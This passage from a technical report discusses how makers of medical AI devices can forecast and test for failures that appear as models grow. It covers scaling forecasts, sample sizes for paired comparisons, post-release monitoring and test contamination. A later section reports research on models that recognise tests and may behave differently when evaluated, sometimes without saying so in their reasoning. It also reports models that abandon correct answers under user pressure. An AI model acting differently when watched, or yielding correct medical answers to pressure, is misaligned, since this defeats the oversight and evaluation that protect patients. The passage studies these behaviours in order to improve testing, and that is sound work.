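They fitted the curve to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from different stages of its training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were close. They also left out the later copies to measure how far ahead the method works. It worked for models with about four times as much training compute on a general-knowledge examination and a set of school mathematics problems, but only about twice as much on the other two tasks.

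That is a small gap in compute for a device maker. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model took almost nine times as much compute to train as the 8-billion-parameter model, because both were trained on about the same amount of text. OpenAI reported forecasting one of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but Snell and colleagues point out that the smaller models already showed that ability.

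The method could still be useful for the insulin app. A supplier could fine-tune small models on a few hundred handwritten notes and estimate when a larger model would read such notes unaided, so the maker would know when to add handwriting to its tests. The maker could not tell from the forecast how often the model would misread a 1 as a 7. A maker renting a closed model also doesn't have the saved copies or loss figures the method needs.

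### A general capability score

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families instead of training their own. They found that three combinations of the scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% by itself. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these combinations to performance on a new task.

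They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. For four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts based on training compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models that September. The formulas stayed accurate even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This method has the strongest record of the three, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't yet exist.

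Since the method uses benchmark scores instead of parameter counts, it also works for closed models. Ruan and colleagues forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models, and found that 12 well-chosen models can be enough to fit a curve. A device maker could feasibly run its clinical cases on that many models.

But an S-shaped curve either only rises or only falls, so it can't describe a failure that rises and then falls. The method also assumes that the error depends on the general abilities that benchmarks measure, but in the simulated general practice described earlier, the model with the best diagnostic accuracy missed more referrals than some weaker ones. Tuning makes prediction harder still. Ruan and colleagues' tests of emergent tasks used models not yet tuned as assistants, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that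 models with similar training compute can differ widely after tuning.

### How often extrapolation fails

The successes above come from a small number of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

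Even a smooth trend may not hold when the test changes. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. On a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as the model design and the number of answer choices. On a reading test, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A maker who changes the device's instructions between the small-model tests and the forecast could also find that the trend no longer holds.

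*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which supplied the 46 tasks, reached a more optimistic conclusion because it forecast the average over many tasks. That average was predictable, but forecasts for individual tasks were much noisier. For a medical device, forecasts for individual strata matter most.

More flexible curves help somewhat. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula whose slope can change, and it extrapolated best on 75% of the language tasks in one benchmark, compared with 10% for the next best formula. But a fitted curve can predict a bend only if the data include the start of it, and the results from the three smaller models in the first section's step example show no sign of one.

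On tasks where larger models sometimes do worse, accuracy often seems to change direction as models grow. In the sweep of vision-language models described earlier, Saxena and colleagues found inverse scaling in 171 combinations of subject and model family. In 87% of these, accuracy changed direction at least once, though some of those changes are probably noise. Saxena and colleagues also recall that after researchers collected tasks on which larger language models did worse, others tested still larger models and found that performance recovered on many of the tasks. Extending the first trend would have given wrong predictions for those tasks.

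### The luck of a training run

A developer usually trains one model of each size, but another run with the same data and design could turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on simple tasks, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values and the order of the data. Performance rose smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped for others.

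The researchers found a similar split in a real language model. They reset part of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in 80 different ways, then trained each copy on the same mixture of news and exam questions. One cluster of copies scored near 0% because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Nearly all copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. On one of the simple tasks, average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful models kept improving with size.

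Larger models may vary less, but if they split in this way, a single forecast failure rate can be misleading. Suppose half the training runs at some size produce a model that fails on 1% of kidney patients, and the other half produce one that fails on 15%. The average is 8%, which describes neither model. A useful forecast would give the probability of getting the worse model.

A supplier may be able to estimate when a capability will emerge while a model is still training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an experiment on 30 small models that differed only in their seeds. The appearance of one internal component predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns, typically with about 15% of training still to go before it did. In a variant where models needed the component for another reason, its appearance gave false alarms in all ten runs that could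 not learn the skill. Adding a second condition removed the false alarms. To apply this method to a clinical error, a supplier would first have to identify the mechanism that causes the error.

### What a clinical forecast might look like

None of these tests of forecasting methods involved a clinical failure rate. Several used a general-knowledge exam that includes medical subjects, but its score counts right answers without separating harmless errors from dangerous ones. Sha and colleagues similarly argue that medical evaluations often miss the particular danger of false reassurance and omissions.

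Wind and colleagues' radiology results, described in the previous section, allow a rough test of such predictions. The predictions in the table below come from a straight line through the error rates of the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on logarithmic scales, extended to 32 billion parameters. All figures are percentages of 200 questions.

| Error | 4 billion | 14 billion | Forecast for 32 billion | Actual |
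|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, no documents | 13.5 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| High-risk, retrieved documents | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Overconfident, no documents | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Overconfident, retrieved documents | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The forecasts get the direction of every change right and miss by two to four questions, which is only slightly better than assuming that the largest model would match the middle one, which misses by two to five. With 200 questions, chance could account for either set of errors. The results are also averages over all kinds of radiology, so they don't show whether a sudden failure in one stratum could be forecast.

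### A test with the largest model held out

A device maker could test whether forecasting works for its own product by predicting the failures of a model that already exists. The steps below build on the size sweep described earlier.

1. Choose an open model family with at least five sizes and build the device around each. Set the largest aside, and keep its results from the people making the forecast.
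2. In each stratum, measure high-risk errors and something finer that leads to them, such as accuracy on each step or the probability of a dangerous dose.
3. Use the smallest models to forecast the second-largest, and keep whichever method does best. One candidate should be the simple rule that nothing changes from one size to the next.
4. Refit that method to every model except the largest. For each stratum, write down a range for the largest model's failure rate, allowing for chance in the test results, and the rate that would block its release.
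5. Test the largest model. Count the strata that got worse without warning separately from the false alarms.
6. Repeat the exercise with another family, and with the next generation of models when it appears.

The separate counts in step 5 are important because most strata will probably change little. If 3 strata out of 50 get worse, a forecast of no change in any stratum is right for 94% of them but misses the 3 that the maker wanted to find.

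If the chosen method predicts all three and raises two false alarms, the maker could reasonably use it to decide which cases to collect for the next model and where to test most heavily. A modest record is good enough for this because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing.

A successful forecast would not justify skipping tests of the new model. The largest model is a single training run, and three correct warnings could be partly luck. A forecast that works from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters may fail at 400 billion, or in a family with different tuning. The forecast also covers only the strata on the maker's list. If the new model's failure rate in a stratum falls outside the forecast range, even below it, the maker should test that stratum more thoroughly, because the trend from the smaller models no longer holds there.

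## How many cases reveal a change between two model versions?

In the running example, 19 kidney cases give a 95% chance of seeing the larger model fail at least once. But one failure doesn't show that anything has changed, because the smaller model also fails in 1% of these cases. To show that the larger model is worse, the maker has to compare the two models' failure rates, which takes more cases. Much of the dispute between testing and monitoring depends on how many more, because a test is easier to justify requiring if it needs 60 cases than if it needs 60,000.

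### The formula for a paired comparison

Suppose the maker runs both versions on the same kidney cases. As in the earlier flip table, only the new model fails in 14.5% of cases and only the old one in 0.5%. For McNemar's test, the number of cases needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{p_d} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_d-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

- $p_d$ is the share of cases that flip in either direction, here 0.145 + 0.005 = 0.15.
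- $\Delta$ is the net change in the failure rate, here 0.145 − 0.005 = 0.14.
- $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two versions are equally good.
- $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real.

This gives 57.7, so the maker needs 58 kidney cases. Since kidney patients make up 2% of practice, a random sample would need about 2,900 cases to include that many.

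Other versions of the calculation give similar answers. A simpler formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives 53 cases. The exact McNemar's test given earlier, which doesn't rely on a normal curve, needs about 60. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test because it is too conservative. They prefer the "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried, and it needed almost no more cases than the approximate test.

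The maker also has to guess the share of flips before the test. If it knows only the two failure rates, it can assume that the versions never fail on the same case. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used this assumption to plan a comparison of two screening tools in Nairobi. For the kidney patients, it would give 16% flips and a test of 62 cases.

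Another option is to recalculate the sample size partway through. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, do this by counting the flips without looking at which side they favour, which doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. In simulations based on a childhood glaucoma trial, power stayed at about 84% whether flips made up 17.5% or 30% of the pairs. They also note that the exact test can never reach the 5% level with five or fewer flips. Nineteen kidney cases would produce about three flips, which is too few to establish a change, though the cases could still reveal a failure.

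Detecting smaller changes takes far more cases. Throughout the table, the old model fails 1% of cases, and the new model passes half of those (0.5% of all cases). The last two columns are for a maker that tests 50 strata.

| New model's failure rate | Kidney cases | Random cases | Cases per stratum, 50 strata | Total, 50 strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 58 | 2,900 | 128 | 6,400 |
| 5% | 243 | 12,150 | 531 | 26,550 |
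| 3% | 587 | 29,350 | 1,278 | 63,900 |

All these figures assume the cases are independent. If they come in groups of $m$ similar cases, the maker has to multiply the total by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how alike the results are within a group. With groups of five and $\rho = 0.2$, the 58 cases become 105. The correction can be much larger: Kotawala found that it raised the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621 for two neighbouring models on a general-knowledge leaderboard, because most of the gap between them came from a few subjects.

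### Testing 50 strata at once

Testing 50 strata requires a correction for false alarms, as a size sweep does. The strictest common one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of strata. Each stratum then needs a test at the 0.1% level, which raises $z_{\alpha}$ to 3.29 and the requirement to 128 cases per stratum. The formula somewhat overestimates the requirement here because the normal curve is a poor approximation with so few flips. The exact test would need about 110 cases per stratum, or 5,500 in all.

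If each stratum makes up 2% of practice, 6,400 random cases would supply about 128 of each, so the maker gains little by choosing cases deliberately. Deliberate selection helps a lot when strata are uneven, because the maker would need 128,000 random cases to get about 128 with a condition that affects one patient in 1,000.

Grading the answers may take more effort than collecting the cases. If two model versions each answer 6,400 cases, a clinician who spends five minutes on each of the 12,800 answers would need more than 1,000 hours. Testing in two stages can reduce the grading. The first stage tests 58 cases per stratum, 2,900 in total, and the second collects new cases only in strata where the new model looks worse. The first stage will miss some real changes, but this plan puts most of the clinicians' time into strata where there is already some evidence of harm.

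### How long monitoring would take

Suppose the maker skips the test and releases the new model. The device handles 500 cases a day, and clinicians review a random 5% of them, or 25 a day. Ten of each day's patients have kidney disease, and the device fails an average of 1.5 of them. Reviewers see an average of only one kidney case every two days.

The reviewers must check 998 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one kidney failure. This takes 40 days, and about 60 failures occur in that time. Reviewing 58 kidney cases takes 116 days, by which point 174 failures have occurred. Those 58 cases can be used for the paired comparison above only if the maker also runs the old version on them.

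| Review plan | Reviews per day | Days to see a kidney failure (95% chance) | Kidney failures by then | Days to review 58 kidney cases | Kidney failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all cases | 25 | 40 | 60 | 116 | 174 |
| 20% of all cases | 100 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| Every kidney case | 10 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The count of 60 failures doesn't depend on how many cases the device handles per day. If reviewers see a randomly chosen share $r$ of cases, about $3/r$ failures occur before they have a 95% chance of having seen one. With more cases per day, the failures accumulate sooner, but the same number of patients experience one. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see and report it immediately. If they recognise only half, the delay doubles to 80 days and the number of failures doubles to about 120.

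A control chart for kidney patients would be faster than the 58-case comparison. With the settings described earlier, it would raise an alarm after about 18 reviewed kidney cases on average, or 37 days. It needs fewer cases because it takes the old 1% failure rate as known and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If nothing had changed, one chart would give a false alarm about every 14 years at this pace, and 50 charts together would give one about every three or four months. A chart of all failures would meanwhile show an improvement, with failures falling from almost 20 a day to about 11.

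Testing before release is clearly better for kidney patients, because 58 cases could prevent dozens of failures. Its advantage is smaller for a stratum that includes one patient in 10,000. A maker would need about 580,000 random cases to compare the versions on that stratum, but monitoring at 25 reviews a day would take about 22 years to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. A device with 10,000 uses a day could reach that chance in 400 days, again after about 60 failures. Monitoring is therefore a realistic way to find very rare failures only if the device is widely used, hospitals pool their results, or something other than random review identifies the cases to check.

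### What existing test sets could detect

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined FDA's public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 323 summaries gave a sample size. The median was 300, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. Only 60 summaries reported an assessment of bias by group, such as sex or age.

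The table shows how many kidney patients such test sets would contain if they made up 2% of cases, as in the running example.

| Test set | Cases | Expected kidney cases |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised device, median | 300 | 6 |
| Authorised device, upper quartile | 700 | 14 |
| Wind and colleagues' radiology questions | 200 | 4 |
| Chen and colleagues' general-practice test set | 485 | 10 |
| All of Chen and colleagues' cases | 2,428 | 49 |

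None reaches 58. A random test of 300 cases would have only a 59% chance of including any of the larger model's kidney failures. Most of the authorised devices read images for a narrow purpose and have fewer strata to cover, so 300 cases can be enough to estimate, for example, how often a program detects a stroke. But a maker who used 300 cases to test a device that answers free-text questions would have almost no chance of showing harm to a small group.

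General AI research has had the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which a 500-case test had about a 25% chance of detecting a modest improvement from one language system to another, while a 2,000-case test had a nearly 80% chance. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods of answering questions about videos disagreed on 35 of 200 items, so the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 percentage points.

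FDA has left the question of sample sizes for generative devices to commenters. According to Innolitics, FDA concedes in its discussion paper that some clinical confirmation studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints". Lenz expects the main difficulty with those studies to be choosing the sample size and the statistical analysis.

### Margins for "no worse than before"

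A maker usually wants to show that an update is safe, but a test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Regulators of drugs and devices therefore use a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they will accept, and ask the maker to rule out anything worse.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point on the overall failure rate. The larger model passes easily because its overall rate falls from 3.94% to 2.26%. It would pass even without the improvement in other patients, since kidney patients are only 2% of the total and a 14-point rise in their failure rate adds just 0.28 points overall. In that case, their failure rate could rise by 50 points before the overall increase reached one point.

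A separate margin for kidney patients would prevent this, but it requires testing many more of them. With a 2-point margin, the maker could test 149 kidney cases and pass if the new model got none wrong that the old one got right. But a new model that was as good as the old one would have a 0.5% chance of such an error in each case, so it would fail this test more than half the time. Testing 313 cases and allowing up to two such errors would let it pass 79% of the time. Ruling out a small rise in failures therefore takes over 300 cases, compared with 58 to detect a large one.

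In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) propose accepting an update only if it stays within the margin on every measure and improves at least one. Those measures can include results for separate patient groups. They also warn of "bio-creep", the gradual decline that can follow when a maker compares each update only with the version before it. If ten updates each pass but raise the failure rate in the same stratum by the full 1-point margin, that rate rises by 10 points in total.

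Comparing every update with the original version limits the total loss in performance, but it lets an improved device get worse again. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple rules of both kinds. Rules that also controlled the number of bad approvals over time reduced bio-creep without blocking many good updates. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same, so they probably make the problem look easier than it is.

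### Checking the results early

A maker that finds five dangerous answers in the first 20 of the 58 cases will want to stop early. But checking repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 5% raises the false-alarm rate. With five evenly spaced checks the rate is about 14%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm would eventually occur.

Sequential tests avoid this by treating each flip as a bet, with a starting stake of 1. If the versions are equally good, a flip is equally likely to go either way. If the new model is as bad as in the example, 29 flips in 30 go against it. Each flip against the new model therefore multiplies the stake by (29/30)/(1/2) = 1.93, and each flip in its favour multiplies it by 0.07. The tester declares the new model worse when the stake reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20 (5%), however often the tester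 checks the results.

Five flips in a row against the new model are enough to stop the test. In the kidney example, the test would stop after about 40 cases on average, compared with the fixed 58. To correct for 50 strata, the tester raises the target to 1,000, which increases the average to about 90 cases. An unlucky test can run much longer than the fixed one. Sequential tests compare less favorably with fixed ones when differences are small. Kotawala calculated that a sequential test of models on a benchmark with 12,032 questions would need 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at a fixed point. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that these bets are formally equivalent to methods used in adaptive clinical trials, which may make them easier for a regulator to accept.

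A tester can also change strata during the test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose each new case from whichever group looks most suspicious. The auditor bets against the claim that the system performs well enough on every group above a certain size, and can sometimes reject it after 20 cases. A device maker could use this method to follow a suspicion about kidney patients without having planned to. But passing such an audit is good evidence of safety only if the auditor's strategy would have found a group on which the device performs badly, and a maker usually can't know whether it would have.

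### Language models as graders

A maker with 12,800 answers to grade will be tempted to have a language model grade them. FDA's discussion paper would allow this if the grader is independent. Innolitics suggests that clinicians could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports to prepare a model that grades the rest.

The grader's errors increase the number of cases needed. Suppose it catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of safe answers. The old model's kidney failure rate would appear to be 5.9% instead of 1%, and the new model's 17.8% instead of 15%. The difference would appear to be 11.9 points instead of 14, and the false flags would create extra flips in both directions. If the grader makes its mistakes independently on the two versions, the maker needs 115 kidney cases, about twice as many as with a perfect grader.

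Testing more cases doesn't correct for a grader that favours one version. A larger model's explanation for a wrong dose may be so convincing that the grader accepts it, while the smaller model's clumsy mistakes are easy to spot. The two versions could then wrongly appear equally safe.

High agreement with clinicians doesn't rule this out. In Chen and colleagues' general-practice benchmark, a language-model grader's agreement with two senior physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.92 for diagnoses and 0.89 for treatments. But the grader had the correct answers to compare against, which is much easier than judging whether unfamiliar advice is dangerous. Innolitics earlier proposed an acceptance rate above 95% for such graders. When a model fails in 1% of cases, a grader that approved every answer would agree with clinicians 99%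 of the time while missing every failure.

It is safer for clinicians to check every answer the grader flags in either version, plus a random sample of those it passes. If they find no dangerous answers among 300 passed ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all passed answers are dangerous. They should do this separately for each version and, where possible, for each dangerous stratum. These checks use up some of the time the grader saved, but take far less time than grading every answer by hand.

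### How many model sizes locate a threshold

Testing two model sizes can show that their failure rates differ, but not where the rate changes. If the 8-billion-parameter model fails on 1% of kidney cases and the 70-billion one on 15%, the jump could be anywhere between them. If the rate jumps only once and stays high, the tester can narrow down the location by repeatedly halving the range. The next model would have about 24 billion parameters, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If it rarely fails, the jump is above 24 billion, and the next test is at about 41 billion. Testing four sizes in total would place the jump within a factor of 1.7, and five within a factor of 1.3.

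The tester can use the same 58 kidney cases for each model. A model with a 1% failure rate would almost always get fewer than four wrong, and one with a 15% rate would get at least four wrong about 98% of the time. Suitable models are hard to find because suppliers rarely offer one at exactly the size the tester wants.

Halving the range also can't establish that the change is a jump. A jump has four unknowns: the failure rate below it, the rate above it, its location and its width. Estimating them takes four sizes, and checking the result takes at least one more. If the failure rate climbs steadily from 1% to 15% over five sizes, it rises only 3.5 percentage points between sizes, and comparing the first two would take about 286 kidney cases. Detecting a failure rate that rises and then falls requires testing sizes across the whole range, because halving the range may discard the part where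 this happens.

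## Do test results hold in clinical use?

A test with enough cases can still mislead if the device behaves differently with patients. This can happen when the maker tests one configuration and sells another, since changing the documents a model receives can change its failure rate. Even if the configurations are identical, the test questions may have been in the model's training data, the model may recognise a test and respond differently, or people may use its answers poorly. If any of these effects grows as models get stronger, pre-market tests will be least reliable for the strongest models, which are also the most likely to have new failures.

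### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. It can hide a capability-dependent failure if the larger model has memorised more of the test. Suppose the larger model in the running example has memorised the answers to half of the test's kidney cases and the smaller model has memorised none. The larger model would still fail on 15% of new kidney patients but on only 7.5% of the test's kidney cases. By the formula in the previous section, the maker would need nearly 150 kidney cases instead of 58 to show that the failure rate had risen.

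Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) provide the most direct medical evidence in *From Small to Large*. They showed a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers only the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Another language model judged whether each attempt matched the original. On average, the larger models' success rates were 7.2 percentage points higher. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, a closed model of undisclosed size.

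Reconstructing a question from its answer options doesn't prove that a model remembers it, because options such as four kidney diseases give away much of the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a language model review 120 successful reconstructions twice. Both times, it classified 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and no distinctive detail that only memory could supply turned up in either review. In another check, the 12 models tried to complete 180 questions from the first half of each. They came close to the original wording in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the source, and in 4 when it didn't.

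The effect on a size comparison also looks small. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. Even if memory caused that whole difference, 7.2% more familiar questions would add only about half a point to the larger models' 10.1-point lead. Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that the questions only the larger model got right were less familiar to it than average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because questions the smaller model failed were probably harder, and harder questions are probably also harder to reconstruct.

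Makers can also contaminate their own tests by tuning a model on public medical questions. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models tuned on such questions could regenerate 14% to 21% of the answer options researchers had removed. A maker who tuned only the new model this way would give it an unfair advantage over the old one.

The multiple-choice format may distort size comparisons more than contamination does. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the larger models' lead widened to 13.4 points. Part of the drop is artificial because some questions make little sense without their options (one asks for "the true statement" about a molar). But patients don't supply answer options. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that experts increasingly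 consider such benchmarks insufficient for judging whether a model is ready for clinical use.

New or private cases are the best remedy for contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping part of each benchmark private, releasing new questions on a dated schedule, and reporting separate scores for questions published after a model's training data ends. A maker can also check a new test for signs of memorisation. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, asked models to complete its passages and found negligible overlap. This result applies only to models of that time, since later ones may train on the published benchmark.

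Recent patient records are probably a device maker's best source of test cases, since they are not online and can date from after the model was trained. If the maker rents the model, it has to send the cases to the supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier from training on them.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with users, which would make the results unrepresentative. It might be more careful because its answers will be graded, or more careless because they will have no consequences.

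*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 general-purpose models can tell tests from real use. The models read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, mostly chats and coding sessions, and answered questions about which were which. Their score was the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed family, the newest model scored highest. For example, OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

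These scores don't show how often a model would think about testing unprompted, or whether it would change its behaviour. They also partly reflect writing style, since Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed came from which model had generated them.

Newer models are often larger, but this doesn't establish that size affects evaluation awareness. Studies comparing models of different sizes have conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that awareness increases steadily with size across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, but it leaves out the Qwen family. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and found no such trend. Manek looked for signs of awareness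 in each model's internal activity and also asked the model whether each of 400 excerpts came from a test or real use. Half came from tests, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | AUROC from internal activity | Accuracy when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59.0 |
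| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 50.7 |

Awareness of being tested varies unevenly with size in Qwen 2.5 and falls with size in Gemma 2. Manek says the earlier study found otherwise partly because it covered only one or two sizes in most families, though it did include five sizes of Gemma 3. All these models are small and old by current standards. A device maker can expect a newer model to recognise tests better than its predecessor, but can't assume that a larger model will recognise them better than a smaller one in the same family.

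Developers' reports on their latest models, known as system cards, describe a clear rise in test awareness between generations. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests of deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. More inference-time compute may therefore increase awareness, although longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to mention it. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

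A model's written reasoning can also leave out some of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports significant rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and says the model doesn't always put it into words. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that stated awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models but had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Evaluation awareness in clinical tests

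Nobody seems to have published a measurement of evaluation awareness on clinical test cases. OpenAI's card includes scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, but its awareness figures come from coding and alignment tests.

The nearest clinical evidence comes from *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), which told models about a test instead of checking whether they recognised one. Four vision-language models with up to 8 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions about scans, and a simulated user then disputed their correct answers. In some conversations, the researchers told the models in their instructions that any documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect real care.

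The disclosure lowered one model's failure rate and raised another's. When the user cited specialists, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 77.8% of its correct answers without the disclosure and 47.3% with it. For the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same arguments produced a rate of 91.1% without the disclosure and 98.1% with it. A maker whose test instructions mention synthetic patients could therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. The disclosure made two claims at once, so Ahmed and colleagues can't tell which one affected the results. A model may also respond differently when it is told about a test than when it infers that it is being tested.

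A device maker can check for the problem in several ways:

- Remove signs of testing from the instructions and cases, such as placeholder names and neat lists of symptoms.
- Mix test cases with records of real use and ask the model which are which. The same version should have answered both sets, or its writing style could give them away. If the model can tell them apart, compare the two sets to find out what differs.
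- Write the same clinical problem as an examination question and as a patient's message, then compare the failures with McNemar's test.
- Replay real conversations with the new model and compare its failure rate with the rate on test cases of the same kind.

Replay isn't perfectly realistic. A judge model compared OpenAI's replayed coding tasks with the originals and mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also recalculated its results without the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned testing. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks, so stated awareness of being tested didn't explain the improvement. A device maker could run the same check if the supplier lets customers see the model's reasoning.

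The maker of a new device has no records of people using it. It could start with messages that patients have sent to a clinic, with permission and names removed, although people may write differently to a nurse than to an app.

### When the public uses a chatbot

A model can also give good answers in tests and still fail to help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever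 they would normally use at home, usually internet searches. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The table shows how the models did when given the full scenario directly, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
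| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 55.5 | 90.8 | 73.2 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

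Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

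The usual pre-market tests would have missed this failure. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on examination questions, but fewer than 20% of their users succeeded on the matching scenarios. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on each scenario did not predict real participants' results. Contamination wasn't the cause, because the doctors had written new scenarios.

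The study can't show whether this gap grows with capability. It compared three models from different companies, using data from August to October 2024. Command R+ was the weakest at naming conditions on its own and did best in conversation, but the difference could be due to chance. The results do suggest that more medical knowledge would have helped little. A perfect model working alone would have scored only about five points higher on naming conditions, while participants' answers scored more than 60 points below the models' own. Newer models may ask better questions, but someone would have to test that with people.

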